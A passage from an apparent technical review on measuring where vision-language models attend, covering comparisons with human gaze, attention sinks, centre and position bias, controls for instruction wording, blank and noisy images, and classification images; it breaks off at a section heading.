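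The last method is to ask the model to name the points it would examine. This works with models whose internals are private, and the answer resembles a list of human fixations. However, it measures the model's ability to report locations, which depends on how developers trained it to point. *AnswerMap* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-4B pointed correctly to a described object 94.5% of the time, while Lingshu-7B, a medical model, did so 46.7% of the time and gave no usable point for 30% of the descriptions. Even a model that points accurately may name sensible places that had no part in how it answers other questions.

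*AnswerMap* also compares several readouts on Qwen3-VL-4B. One test takes the model's own point as the reference and measures how often the map ranks that point's cell above a random cell (AUC, where chance is 0.5). The other covers the brightest eighth of the map with grey and counts how many previously correct TextVQA answers change. The second-to-last row is the paper's own method, in which the model is shown one strip of the image at a time and asked whether the object is in it.

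| Readout | Agreement with the model's point (AUC) | Correct answers that changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% |
| Gradient-based relevancy | 0.656 | 36.8% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% |
| Questions about single strips | 0.824 | 53.4% |
| Random map or region | 0.486 | 8.2% |

Raw attention does worse than chance at finding the model's own point, probably in large part because of how the attention is read out. In the same model, Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that sinks held 73% of the attention on the image. Removing them increased the share of images where the token with the most attention was on the right object from 0% to 41%. Someone who measured only raw weights could easily conclude that this model ignores its instructions.

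### Whether attention weights explain the answer

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain what a model does. *AnswerMap* recounts that the dispute began with text models. Jain and Wallace showed that very different sets of attention weights could lead to the same prediction, which makes it hard to treat any one set as the explanation. Serrano and Smith found that the weights were only a noisy guide to which inputs mattered.

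A reasonable reply is that the model may still have used its original attention weights, even if other weights would have given the same answer. In the same way, a person who reads the time from one clock has used that clock, even if a second clock would have shown the same time.

Work on vision models offers some support to both sides. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the common assumption that an answer is more trustworthy when attention is concentrated on relevant regions. In three models, the structure of the attention map had almost no relation to whether the answer was right. A classifier trained on 11 features of the maps predicted correctness only 52% to 55% of the time, although a more elaborate one did better in one type of model. The study also reports that attention was causally necessary for the answers. Both results can hold because a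 model can rely on the patches it attends to and still misread them. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes such cases, in which attention was on the right region but the text gave the object the wrong attribute.

A causal test changes something and observes the effect on the answer, so it can show whether a bright patch in an attention map mattered. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports such a test on a model with a component that selects image regions. Masking the regions with the most attention cut accuracy on V* from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. This is strong evidence that the component's map shows what the answers depend on. Kang and colleagues' experiment with sinks gave the opposite result for a different kind of bright patch, and it would have been impossible to distinguish the two kinds from the attention weights alone.

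Causal tests have also shown that a patch can matter without lying on the relevant object. *Where To Look?* (2026) corrupted images and measured each token's contribution to the answer. Some tokens had large effects, but they did not consistently lie on the object the question was about. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures of coloured squares and found that background tokens held part of the information about which square was on the left. Because the encoder mixes information between patches, bright spots in a map's background may show attention to task-relevant information stored where a person would not look for it. This is also a reason to be careful about judging a readout by how sensible its maps look, which Schwenke and Atzmueller call confirmation bias.

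### Measuring the match with human gaze

To compare a model with people, researchers put its map and the human fixation map on the same grid. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If a_i is the model's value at patch i, h_i is the human value, and ā and h̄ are the averages, then

r = Σ(a_i − ā)(h_i − h̄) / √(Σ(a_i − ā)² × Σ(h_i − h̄)²)

The linear correlation between two maps is 1 when they have the same pattern, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Rank correlation applies the same formula after replacing each value with its rank from darkest to brightest.

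Pearson and rank correlation can differ widely. The clock and microwave maps in the kitchen example have a rank correlation of 0.05 but a Pearson correlation of 0.99, because the sink is so much brighter than everything else. Without the sink, the Pearson correlation is −0.78. Rank correlation is less affected by a few extreme values, but it gives the order of the dark patches as much weight as the order of the bright ones. In a map of 196 patches, most are dark, and their order may be mostly noise.

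Other measures use the fixations themselves. One is AUC, with the places where people looked used in place of the model's point. Another is normalised scanpath saliency, or NSS, which rescales the map to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the fixated points. An NSS of 1 means that the map's values at those points are, on average, one standard deviation above the average for the whole map.

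Entropy measures how spread out a map is, whichever patches are bright. For weights p_i that add up to 1,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The entropy of an attention map measures how widely the attention is spread. An even spread over 196 patches gives 7.6 bits, and all the weight on one patch gives 0. Researchers can use entropy to check whether a model narrows its attention for a specific question as people do, but sinks also interfere with this measure. If one sink takes 66% of the weight and the other 195 patches share the rest equally, the entropy is about 3.5 bits, so the map looks highly focused even though the model has selected nothing in the picture.

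A model's correlation with human gaze is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. Researchers estimate this human-to-human ceiling by splitting the viewers into two groups and correlating the groups' maps. If the two maps correlate at 0.70, a model that scores 0.56 reaches 80% of the ceiling. Both groups must be doing the same task, because mixing people who were looking for the clock with people who were looking for the microwave would lower the ceiling and make the model look better than it is. Small groups also lower the ceiling, because maps from a few viewers are noisy. If the model is then compared with the map from all viewers, it can even appear to exceed the ceiling.

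Centre bias needs its own correction. One option is to score a plain blob in the middle of the image and report how much better the model does. Another is to change AUC so that the comparison points are places where people looked in other images, which are also mostly central. A third is the partial correlation, which removes what the model's map m and the human map h both share with a central blob c:

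r_mh·c = (r_mh − r_mc × r_hc) / √((1 − r_mc²)(1 − r_hc²))

If a model's map correlates with human gaze at 0.50 and both correlate with the central blob at 0.70, the partial correlation is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. Their shared bias towards the centre accounts for nearly all of the agreement. In *AnswerMap*, the average position of Qwen3-VL-4B's best-layer attention fell on the described object 40.0% of the time, while always choosing the centre of the image did so 40.5% of the time. Partial correlation can also overcorrect, since people sometimes look at the middle because the thing they need is there.

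### Choosing the head that looks most human

Some comparisons with people choose the heads or layers that best match human gaze. With 1,024 heads to choose from, the best match will look good even if no head has anything to do with gaze. Suppose the heads are independent and their correlations with a fixation map are pure noise, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which is roughly what to expect from a map with 100 independent locations. The best head will then have a correlation of about 0.32.

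Averaging over many images reduces the effect of this kind of luck. Choosing heads on one set of images and testing them on another removes its effect on the score. Neither method corrects for a head that always favours the middle of the frame. Centre bias makes such a head match people's gaze on the first set, so it gets chosen and then matches again on the second. Researchers therefore need to correct for centre bias before choosing heads.

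Choosing a separate head for each instruction is worse. Suppose one head always favours the left of the kitchen, where the clock is, and another always favours the right, where the microwave is. If the researcher picks the head that best matches people's gaze for each question, the map will move from the clock to the microwave when the question changes. This would look like goal-driven attention, even though neither head responded to the question. Researchers therefore have to use the same heads for every instruction.

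The problem is milder in the studies of where attention falls in the image. Merlo and colleagues built a summary score from the quarter of layers that attended most to the target in the same images, which inflates the score's overall level, though not necessarily the differences between kinds of object. *AnswerMap* picked the best of 36 layers using 200 examples that were also among its 800 test examples. The overlap could only have raised attention's score, which was still below chance. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues chose their layer on a small held-out sample, then compared it with averaging relative attention over every layer. With averaging, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA was 55.45%, slightly higher than with the chosen layer.

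## How neutral images and changed instructions separate the two influences

Asking the same model about the clock and then about the microwave in the same photograph shows whether the instruction affects its attention, but not how much salience matters, because anything that attracts attention equally under both questions cancels out when the results are compared.

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, used this design with two models and 4,887 photographs. Zhang asked each model to name the points it would examine, either to search for an object such as a bottle or to remember the picture for a later test. Other researchers had already recorded where ten people looked when doing each task with the same photographs. If the models' attention is goal-driven in the way people's is, the points they name for each task should match people's fixations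 during that task better than those during the other.

Both halves of the prediction are necessary because a model that ignored its instructions could still match search fixations better under either task. People who are searching tend to look straight at the target, which may make their fixations easier to predict. Both models showed the full crossover, but Zhang never altered the photographs, so the result doesn't show how much salience influenced the models' attention.

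### Moving the salience

To measure salience, the researcher keeps the question fixed and makes a different part of the picture stand out. Changing the contrast does this without changing what is in the picture, as replacing a white clock with a red one would. Anderson, Donk and Meeter (2016), in *The influence of a scene preview on eye movement behavior*, matched the brightness of the two sides of each photograph, then made two versions with the same objects in the same places, one with less contrast on the left and one with less on the right.

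Contrast can also be varied in finer steps. *The relation of phase noise and luminance contrast to overt attention* (2006) found that people's gaze shifted towards higher contrast, roughly in proportion to the contrast. The shift was the same when the researchers added phase noise, which breaks up the shapes in a picture, so it did not depend on people recognising what they saw.

But an object's contrast has to differ from that of its surroundings to have this effect. *Attention in natural scenes* ('t Hart, Schmidt and colleagues, 2013) reports that people looked more at an animal or vehicle when its contrast was raised relative to the background. Changing the contrast of the whole picture made no difference, and lowering the object's contrast while raising the background's had little effect. A researcher who changes the contrast and finds no shift in attention may therefore have failed to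 change the object's salience. If the change is so strong that a model can no longer read a faded clock, the model may attend to the clock less because the information is gone. Asking the model to read the clock in both versions would show whether it still can.

### Combining the two changes

A factorial design combines every instruction with every version of the image, so two instructions and two versions give four conditions. In the kitchen photograph, region A contains the clock and region B contains the microwave. The table gives invented numbers for region A's share of the attention on these two regions, so when region A has 0.70, region B has 0.30. Attention sinks elsewhere do not affect this share. The middle columns show what to expect if only one thing influences attention, and the last column gives an example in which several things do.

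| Question about | Region that stands out | Only the instruction matters | Only salience matters | Only a fixed preference for A matters | Mixed example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| A | B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

For the mixed example, the effects are:

Instruction effect = (0.70 + 0.50)/2 − (0.40 + 0.20)/2 = 0.30

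Salience effect = (0.70 + 0.40)/2 − (0.50 + 0.20)/2 = 0.20

Interaction = (0.70 − 0.50) − (0.40 − 0.20) = 0

Asking about region A raises its share of attention by 0.30 on average, and making it stand out raises it by 0.20. Salience has the same effect under both instructions, so the interaction is zero. The four shares average 0.45 instead of 0.50, so region B also draws slightly more attention for some other reason, such as its position or the training data.

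Ordinary sets of questions and photographs rarely cover all four conditions. People tend to ask about things that stand out, so most examples fall in the top and bottom rows. Those two rows differ by 0.50, but without the other two we can't tell how much of that difference comes from the question.

If the two regions are interchangeable, the interaction has to be 0, because asking about A when A stands out is the mirror image of asking about B when B stands out. An interaction of 0 therefore doesn't show whether following an instruction weakens the effect of salience. Testing that requires a third instruction that concerns neither region. Suppose that, under this instruction, moving the salience from B to A raised A's share from 0.25 to 0.65. The salience effect would then be 0.40, twice as large as when the instruction concerned one of the regions.

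Even that comparison needs care, because softmax compresses differences near 0 and 1. In a single attention head, with one patch per region, A's share is

1/(1 + e^(−d))

where d is A's score minus B's score. Suppose that asking about A adds 1.5 to d, and that salience adds 0.5 when it is on A and subtracts 0.5 when it is on B. When the question is about A, d is 2 or 1, so the share is 0.88 or 0.73, a difference of 0.15. Under an irrelevant instruction, d is 0.5 or −0.5, and the share is 0.62 or 0.38, a difference of 0.24. The instruction seems to have weakened salience, yet salience changed d by exactly 1 both times. Comparing ln(share/(1 − share)), which equals d, removes the illusion.

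### The same test on people

Einhäuser, Rutishauser and Koch varied both salience and task in *Task-demands can immediately reverse the effects of sensory-driven saliency* (2008). They made the contrast of outdoor photographs increase gradually from one side to the other and recorded where people looked. When people viewed the pictures freely, their gaze immediately favoured the high-contrast side. When they searched for a bull's-eye that was equally likely to be on either side, that bias disappeared. When the bull's-eye was always on the low-contrast side, their gaze favoured that side from the start.

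The disappearance of the bias is clearer evidence for the influence of goals than its reversal. If the target is always on the low-contrast side, people can learn from experience to look there, so selection history may contribute to the reversal. When the target is equally likely to be on either side, experience gives them no reason to favor one. Selection history is less of a problem with a model, because it can be shown each image in a separate conversation, with no memory of the previous ones.

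Another experiment replaced the contrast gradient with flicker at five times per second. In free viewing, flicker attracted people's gaze less persistently than contrast did, but people took longer to override it. How strongly a feature attracts gaze in free viewing is therefore not enough to predict how easily a task can override it. In a further experiment, people searched for a spot of raised contrast instead of a bull's-eye, and a slight bias towards the salient side remained, possibly because they had been told to look for contrast. An experiment that uses contrast to move salience should therefore avoid instructions such as "find the brightest object", which make salience part of the goal.

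Later work showed that the bias does not disappear completely during search. In *It depends on when you look at it* (2015), people memorised or searched photographs with similar contrast gradients. In both tasks, first eye movements that started quickly were more likely to land in a high-contrast region than slower or later ones. Anderson and colleagues put the limit for this effect at about 300 milliseconds. A brief preview that told people roughly what was in the scene did not completely remove it. An average over a whole search can therefore hide a short period when salience matters.

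van Zoest, Van der Stigchel and Donk (2017), in *Conditional control in visual selection*, argue more generally that goals and stimuli are not equally able to influence selection at every moment. A model has layers instead of milliseconds, but averaging over all of them could hide an effect of salience in the same way, so it makes sense to calculate the effects for each layer separately.

Abeles, Amit and Yuval-Greenberg (2018), in *Oculomotor behavior during non-visual tasks*, tested what happens when the picture is irrelevant to the task. Twenty people started from a three-digit number and kept adding or subtracting 7 in their heads while a photograph was on the screen, usually for four to six seconds. The researchers told them that the photographs had nothing to do with the arithmetic. In other blocks, the same people explored photographs to prepare for a memory test.

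The researchers used NSS to score the salience of the places people looked at, where 0 is the average for the whole picture. The score was 3.53 when people explored and 2.18 when they did arithmetic. A simulated viewer with the same habits, such as looking at the centre, but whose gaze did not depend on the current picture, scored 0.46. After removing that baseline, about 56% of the influence of salience remained during arithmetic. This result was the same for addition and subtraction problems, although subtraction was harder.

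Abeles and colleagues made two choices that could have inflated the scores. They used 90 photographs for which a salience program had already predicted people's gaze well, and they computed salience with a neural network trained on human fixations, which can learn that people look at faces and other meaningful things. Their second experiment avoided both problems by replacing the photographs with a four-by-four grid in which half the cells contained randomly moving dots. The average scores correspond to about 68% of people's fixations during arithmetic being on cells with dots, compared with about 48% for the simulated viewer.

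Salience thus had a clear influence during arithmetic but almost none on average during the search for a bull's-eye. The search gave people other places to look, whereas the arithmetic didn't require them to look at anything, so a non-visual task is a good condition for measuring stimulus-driven attention. Abeles and colleagues argue that such a task is closer to having no visual goal than free viewing is, because people told just to look may set themselves tasks such as memorising the scene.

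### What makes an image neutral

"Neutral" can mean several things, and an image that is neutral in one way may be useless for testing another.

An empty image, such as a plain grey rectangle, cannot show whether a model selects objects according to its instructions, because it contains no objects. All its patches have the same pixels, so their tokens differ only in position, and different questions can only make the model favour different positions. If the attention map stays the same, the instruction may still be effective, because there was nothing relevant to select. If the map changes, the model may have learned where objects usually appear, such as clocks high on a wall and microwaves lower down. A fair neutral image needs a candidate location for each task, and the candidates must be equally salient.

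In an image that is balanced in salience, the clock and the microwave stand out equally, but their content may still attract different amounts of attention. *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes*, a review, describes experiments in which people rated how bright a scene was or counted its bright patches. Neither task depended on what the objects were. Even so, once the researchers separated the meaning of each region from its salience, only meaning explained where people looked. 't Hart and colleagues also found that local changes in contrast attracted people's gaze less than objects did. A face and a patch of wall with the same contrast are therefore a poor pair of candidates. A practical check is to give the model an irrelevant instruction and keep only images in which the two candidates receive about the same attention.

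Position needs balancing too. Wolf and Lappe (2021), in *Salient objects dominate the central fixation bias when orienting toward images*, asked people to look at the centre of an image, at a salient object or at a point halfway between them. Whatever the instruction, people's early eye movements were involuntarily biased towards the centre, and more strongly towards the salient object. The two candidate objects should therefore be equally far from the centre, and each should appear on the left in half of the images. Swapping the objects is better than mirroring the photograph, which is quicker but would make a clock show the wrong time.

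An ambiguous image favours neither of two readings, but it can test attention only if those readings depend on different parts of the picture. In the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, the same lines form the duck's beak and the rabbit's ears, so questions about the beak and the ears require the same patches. The answer could change while the attention map stayed the same, which would show an effect on interpretation but not on where the model attends.

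An image can also lack the object that the instruction names, as about half of Zhang's photographs did. These photographs were chosen for the original dataset so that the missing object would fit the scene, like a sink in a kitchen, and people could not tell that it was absent from the type of room alone. Such images are not neutral in the sense used here, because a bottle, for example, would more likely be on a table than on a ceiling. They are useful because a model cannot succeed merely by finding the object named in the question.

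### Separating the goal from the wording

Two instructions differ in their words as well as their goals, so a shift in attention could come from the wording alone. The most direct control is to paraphrase each instruction several ways and measure how much attention varies across the paraphrases. A difference between instructions has to exceed this variation to count as an effect of the goal. *PARC* (2025) describes how to paraphrase a question without changing its answer, by turning it into a command or by making it shorter or longer.

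The noise floor can be high. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, a study of 158 yes-or-no questions about medical images, rewording alone changed the answer 14.6% of the time. *PSF-Med* (2026) found 41% less attention on the correct region for questions where rewording changed the answer than for questions where it did not. Because some questions are much less stable than others, a researcher should measure the noise floor for the questions being used instead of borrowing a figure from another experiment.

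*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used different question wordings to test whether a model's answers depended on information in its text tokens or in its image tokens. When questions about synthetic images asked where one object was in relation to another, the text tokens determined 98.0% of answers with the original wording and 86.5% with another. They dominated under every wording. When the task was to recognise an object, however, changing from multiple-choice to open questions changed which tokens dominated.

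Paraphrases also allow a statistical test. With five wordings of each of two instructions, there are 126 ways to split the ten wordings into two groups of five. By chance alone, the split by instruction would give the largest difference in attention less than 1% of the time.

The instructions should also match in format. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) rewrote each question in open-ended, yes-or-no and multiple-choice forms that all required the same information from the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the object in question received 19% of the attention for open-ended questions, about 12% for yes-or-no questions and about 13% for multiple-choice questions. Changing the form of the question itself mattered about three times as much as changing an added instruction such as "Answer with Yes or No".

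By this standard, "What time is it?" and "Is the microwave on?" are a poor pair, because one is open-ended and the other is a yes-or-no question. "What time does the clock show?" and "What time does the microwave show?" are a better pair, because they differ in only one word and call for the same kind of answer.

Zhang's two prompts ask for points in the same format but differ in other ways. The search prompt tells the model to point to the target if it is clearly visible and to list other locations only if it isn't. The memory prompt always asks for several locations, ranked by how likely they are to draw the model's attention. Some of the difference between the two sets of points could therefore come from the number of points requested or from the memory prompt's explicit mention of attention. The number of points is less of a problem for photographs without the target, because both prompts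 then ask for a list.

Zhang also repeated the comparison with attention weights instead of points, but used different layers for each instruction. In Qwen, the maps for searching came from layers 26 to 44 and those for memorising from layer 24. Zhang had chosen these layers using 54 other photographs, partly by how well their maps matched human gaze under the same task. Some of the difference between the maps may therefore come from the layers, a problem that doesn't affect the points the model named.

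An irrelevant instruction controls for the presence of a question. Abhinandan and colleagues placed two questions before the same image and compared how each changed the image tokens. The maps of these changes correlated at 0.98, so nearly all of the pattern was common to both questions. A researcher who compared one of the questions with no question would have mistaken this shared effect for goal-driven attention. A better comparison is a question of similar length that does not require the image, such as a sum, the closest equivalent to the mental arithmetic used by Abeles and colleagues.

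Zhang instead took a baseline from within the prompt. For each part of the image, Zhang took the attention from the target's name, "bottle", and subtracted the attention from the other words. This removes places that attract attention from every word, but words after "bottle" can take in information from it, so the subtraction may also remove some of the instruction's effect.

Even with a well-matched pair of questions, attention may shift because training led the model to associate the word "clock" with clock patches, whether or not the task requires the clock. Photographs without the target make such matching harder, though a model may still associate "bottle" with tables. A stricter test separates naming an object from requiring it. "Is it too late for breakfast?" requires the clock in the kitchen without naming it, while "Ignore the clock and tell me what is on the table" names the clock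 without requiring it. The clock should receive more attention under the breakfast question if attention follows the task, and less if it follows word matching.

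## What models attend to in blank, noisy and ambiguous images

A model's attention weights add up to 1 even when the image is a plain black rectangle with nothing to select. Any bright spots on the attention map show where the model puts weight before salience or content has any influence, and much of this depends on position.

### Attention on a blank canvas

Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, gave InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, a black image and the request "Please describe the image." They estimated each token's influence on the answer, called its relevance, by tracing the token's contribution through all the layers. Fewer than 10% of the image tokens accounted for more than half of the relevance. The distribution was similarly skewed in LLaVA-1.5, and it hardly changed in either model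 when the image was white or random noise.

The paper also claims that the pattern stays the same across queries, but the experiment it cites for this used only one request. So we don't know whether the model, given a black canvas, would attend to different tokens when asked about a clock than when asked about a microwave. InstructBLIP is also a poor model for locating attention, because it condenses the image into 32 tokens that don't correspond to particular patches, so attention can concentrate on three of those tokens without concentrating on any part of the image.

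Attention to empty patches may not matter much for the output. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) compared the vectors in the final layer of Qwen2.5-VL when the model received no image, a white image, noise or a real photograph. The vectors for white images and noise correlated highly with those for no image, while photographs changed the vectors much more.

### Position in the encoder and in the language model

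Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, tested whether an encoder's vector for a patch reveals where the patch is. They fitted a linear formula that predicts a patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates from its vector, using about 2.5% of the patches in an image, and scored the predictions on patches they had left out:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true coordinate, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average coordinate. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than always guessing the average. In pure noise, no patch's content can reveal its location, yet some encoders scored close to 1.

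| Encoder | Random noise | Photographs of textures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 (small) | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| DINOv3 (small) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| CLIP | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Classifier trained with labels | −0.05 | −0.01 |

DINOv2's vectors also formed a spatial pattern when every pixel of the image was zero. The pattern is partly the same across images, since a formula fitted to one microscope picture still scored 0.59 on another.

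These scores describe the patch vectors, not the attention weights. Position can influence the weights through the queries and keys, but it may not, depending on the learned matrices. Encoders also seem to work without this much information about position. Pawlowsky and colleagues retrained DINOv2 with a scheme that depends only on the distance between patches, and the coordinates could no longer be predicted when the input was noise. The retrained model labelled the regions of ordinary photographs about as well as the original (0.769 versus 0.762).

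Models built on CLIP don't treat all positions alike, even though CLIP's own score is near zero. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing a photograph in each cell of a three-by-three grid in turn, filling the other cells with unrelated photographs, and asking whether any of the nine matched a caption. The right answer was always yes. With 10,000 photographs, LLaVA-1.6, which uses CLIP, was right between 65.9% and 77.8% of the time, depending on which cell held the matching photograph. Accuracy also varied by cell in newer models, from 68.0% to 76.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 80.0% to 84.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

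Zhu and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy between cells to the language model's causal mask, which lets later patches receive information from earlier ones but not the reverse. In support, they found that the encoders' output matched the caption about equally well wherever the photograph was. When they added a summary of the whole image to each image token inside the language model, accuracy varied less between cells, though in InternVL3 the variance fell only from 2.82 to 2.56. The summary also raised accuracy in every cell, so it may have helped for reasons unrelated to the mask.

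The favoured position differs from model to model. In the grid test, the centre was the best cell for Gemma-3n but tied for the worst for LLaVA-1.6. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) reports a centre bias in the CLIP family, measured as the gap in accuracy between central and off-centre objects. In its test with real photographs, however, the central objects are all on top of something, while the others are beside or under it, so the relation between the objects could explain part of the gap. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) found that Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for longer captions, favours the beginning and end of an image over the middle.

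Position can affect what a model describes first, even when the prompt gives explicit instructions. *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models given a neutral prompt described the content on the left first 97% of the time, and that a substantial bias remained when the prompt specified a direction. The order of a description is only indirect evidence of attention, but this bias means that the first object mentioned may not be the most salient or relevant.

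### Subtracting position

Position has to come out of the calculation before anyone credits the rest to the goal or the stimulus. Suppose that a patch's attention score is the sum of a position term p, an instruction term g and an image term v. After softmax, the weight is proportional to

e^p × e^g × e^v

With a blank image and a generic request, g and v are about the same for every patch, so the weight is proportional to e^p. Dividing the first weight by this one leaves e^g × e^v, which is equivalent to subtracting the position term p from the scores.

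In this invented example, the clock is in a part of the image that the model weights heavily anyway. The last column shows each weight divided by its blank-image weight, with the results rescaled to add up to 1.

| Input | Raw weights (clock, microwave) | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blank image | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Kitchen, question about the clock | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.50, 0.50) |
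| Kitchen, question about the microwave | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.20, 0.80) |

The raw weights suggest that the model attends to the clock when asked about it but has no clear preference when asked about the microwave. After the weights are divided by those for a blank image, the model shows no preference when asked about the clock and a strong one when asked about the microwave. Relative attention, which divides by the weights for a generic request about the same photograph, would also remove the position term, but it would remove the effect of salience too, which the blank-image correction keeps.

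Fazli and colleagues use the same division to reduce hallucinations. They mix the corrected weights with the original ones, and found that the mix worked best with 30% to 70% corrected weights. At 90% or more, the text often deteriorated, so some of the uneven weighting is probably useful. Combined with a step that increases attention to the image when the model is uncertain, the method cut the rate of hallucinated sentences in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions from 55.2% to 39.2%.

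A blank image may overstate the influence of position in ordinary pictures. In Pawlowsky and colleagues' tests, position was easier to predict from noise than from photographs of textures for all but one of the encoders with a strong bias. Real scores also may not be simple sums of the effects of position and content. Swapping the clock and the microwave within a photograph avoids both problems, so it is a good check on the correction.

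### Blank video, noise and leading prompts

An empty image can also show whether a model's answer depends on the image at all. *MIRAGE* (2026) removed the images from visual questions and found that most of the leading models it tested still answered confidently, 90% to 100% of the time under some prompts. The more recent *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) also describes plausible answers to blank images. Its training method eliminates these answers but makes the model refuse some questions about valid images.

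*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) presents REVEAL, a benchmark that includes questions about cooking videos in which every frame is black. The right answer is that the video doesn't show what the question asks about. People got all of these questions right. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 9.3% right with ten seconds of black video and 1.0% with 45 seconds, and GPT-5-nano got 56.8%. The other models also usually gave some other answer, often the normal order of steps in a recipe.

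To look inside a model, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B real video, blank video and random noise, with either a neutral prompt or one that implied an answer. They compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the next word, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w))

P(w) is the probability of word w after the real video, and Q(w) is its probability after the blank video or noise. The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and grows as they differ more.

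| Measurement | Neutral prompt | Leading prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divergence, real video from blank | 4.27 | 0.48 |
| Divergence, real video from noise | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| Peak attention on the real video in any layer | 70.6% | 35.2% |

If a model can answer only yes or no and gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 after the real video, a divergence of 1.98 (using natural logarithms) would mean that the probability of "yes" falls to about 0.08 after noise, and a divergence of 0.10 would mean that it falls to about 0.72. Replacing the video with static therefore made little difference to the output under the leading prompt, though Sethuraman and colleagues slightly overstate this when they call the output "effectively invariant".

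Attention to the video also fell as the prompt grew more leading. When the model produced its first word, the video received 24.6% of the attention under a neutral prompt, 21.6% under a weakly leading one, 20.1% under a strongly leading one and 11.8% under an assertive one.

In a related experiment, the researchers compared prompts such as "How many people are in this video?" with false claims that ended in "do you agree?" Attention to the video was lower with the false claims in every layer of all three models they tested. The drop was about three times as large in models trained to follow instructions as in a version without that training, and it was concentrated in the later layers. But the two kinds of prompt also differ in format, and *Tinted Frames* found that yes-or-no questions draw less attention to the relevant object than open-ended ones, so the false claims may not account for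 the whole drop.

The four-step result comes from a single model, and Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that measuring attention doesn't prove that the lost attention changed the answers. The result also concerns only how much attention the video receives as a whole. A leading prompt could halve that amount and leave the rest on the same parts of the video. This is therefore evidence that instructions affect how much the model relies on the video, but not yet evidence of goal-driven selection within it.

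### Classification images

Noise can also reveal which parts of an image an observer relies on. In a typical experiment, the researcher adds a new noise pattern to a faint picture on every trial, and the observer decides which of two pictures it was, such as a 1 or a 7. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, explain how to turn the answers into a classification image:

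c = (n̄₁₂ + n̄₂₂) − (n̄₁₁ + n̄₂₁)

The first subscript is the picture and the second is the answer, so n̄₁₂ is the average noise pattern over the trials in which the picture was 1 and the observer answered 2. The formula subtracts the noise that went with answer 1 from the noise that went with answer 2, whatever the picture was.

To see why this works, suppose the observer multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and answers 2 if the total is high enough. The weights form a template w. Any noise pattern is the sum of a part in the direction of w and a part at right angles to it. The second part doesn't change the total, so if the noise is independent and normally distributed in each pixel, that part is unrelated to the answer and averages to zero. This leaves only the part along w, so c is proportional to the template.

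For example, an observer might use only pixel A and answer 2 whenever the noise there is positive. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, pixel A averages 0.80 on trials with answer 2 and −0.80 on trials with answer 1, whichever picture was shown, so c = (0.80 + 0.80) − (−0.80 − 0.80) = 3.20. Pixel B averages 0 for both answers, so c is 0 there. With a template spread evenly over a 28-by-28 image, c is only about 0.11 at each pixel. Random variation in c is about 0.4 after 100 trials and 0.04 after 10,000, so the method needs many trials to detect such a small value. A network can process a million small images in minutes, while a person would tire long before finishing.

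Borji and Lin gave a million images of pure noise to a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, then averaged the images it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. As templates for classifying real digits, the ten averages were right 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The averages from a simpler classifier, logistic regression, did not look like digits but were right 47.6% of the time. A template can therefore reveal a lot about what a model relies on without making sense to a person, which is another reason not to judge a map by its appearance.

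The method worked less well on more varied pictures. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the averages classified photographs with 23.7% accuracy, though they didn't resemble the objects. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the best network's averages reached 0.18%, against 0.1% by chance, and several other networks did no better than chance. The best network assigned none of the million noise images to 564 of the classes, so those classes had no template. The noise images were also much smaller than the pictures the networks had learned from.

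A digit classifier always performs the same task, so its templates reflect its training. With a vision-language model, a researcher could also test the effect of the instruction by showing the model the same noise with a question about a clock and then with one about a microwave. If the two templates were concentrated in different places, the instruction would have changed which parts of the image affected the answer. The model might answer "no" every time it saw pure noise, so the researcher would probably need to add faint objects.

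### Ambiguous pictures

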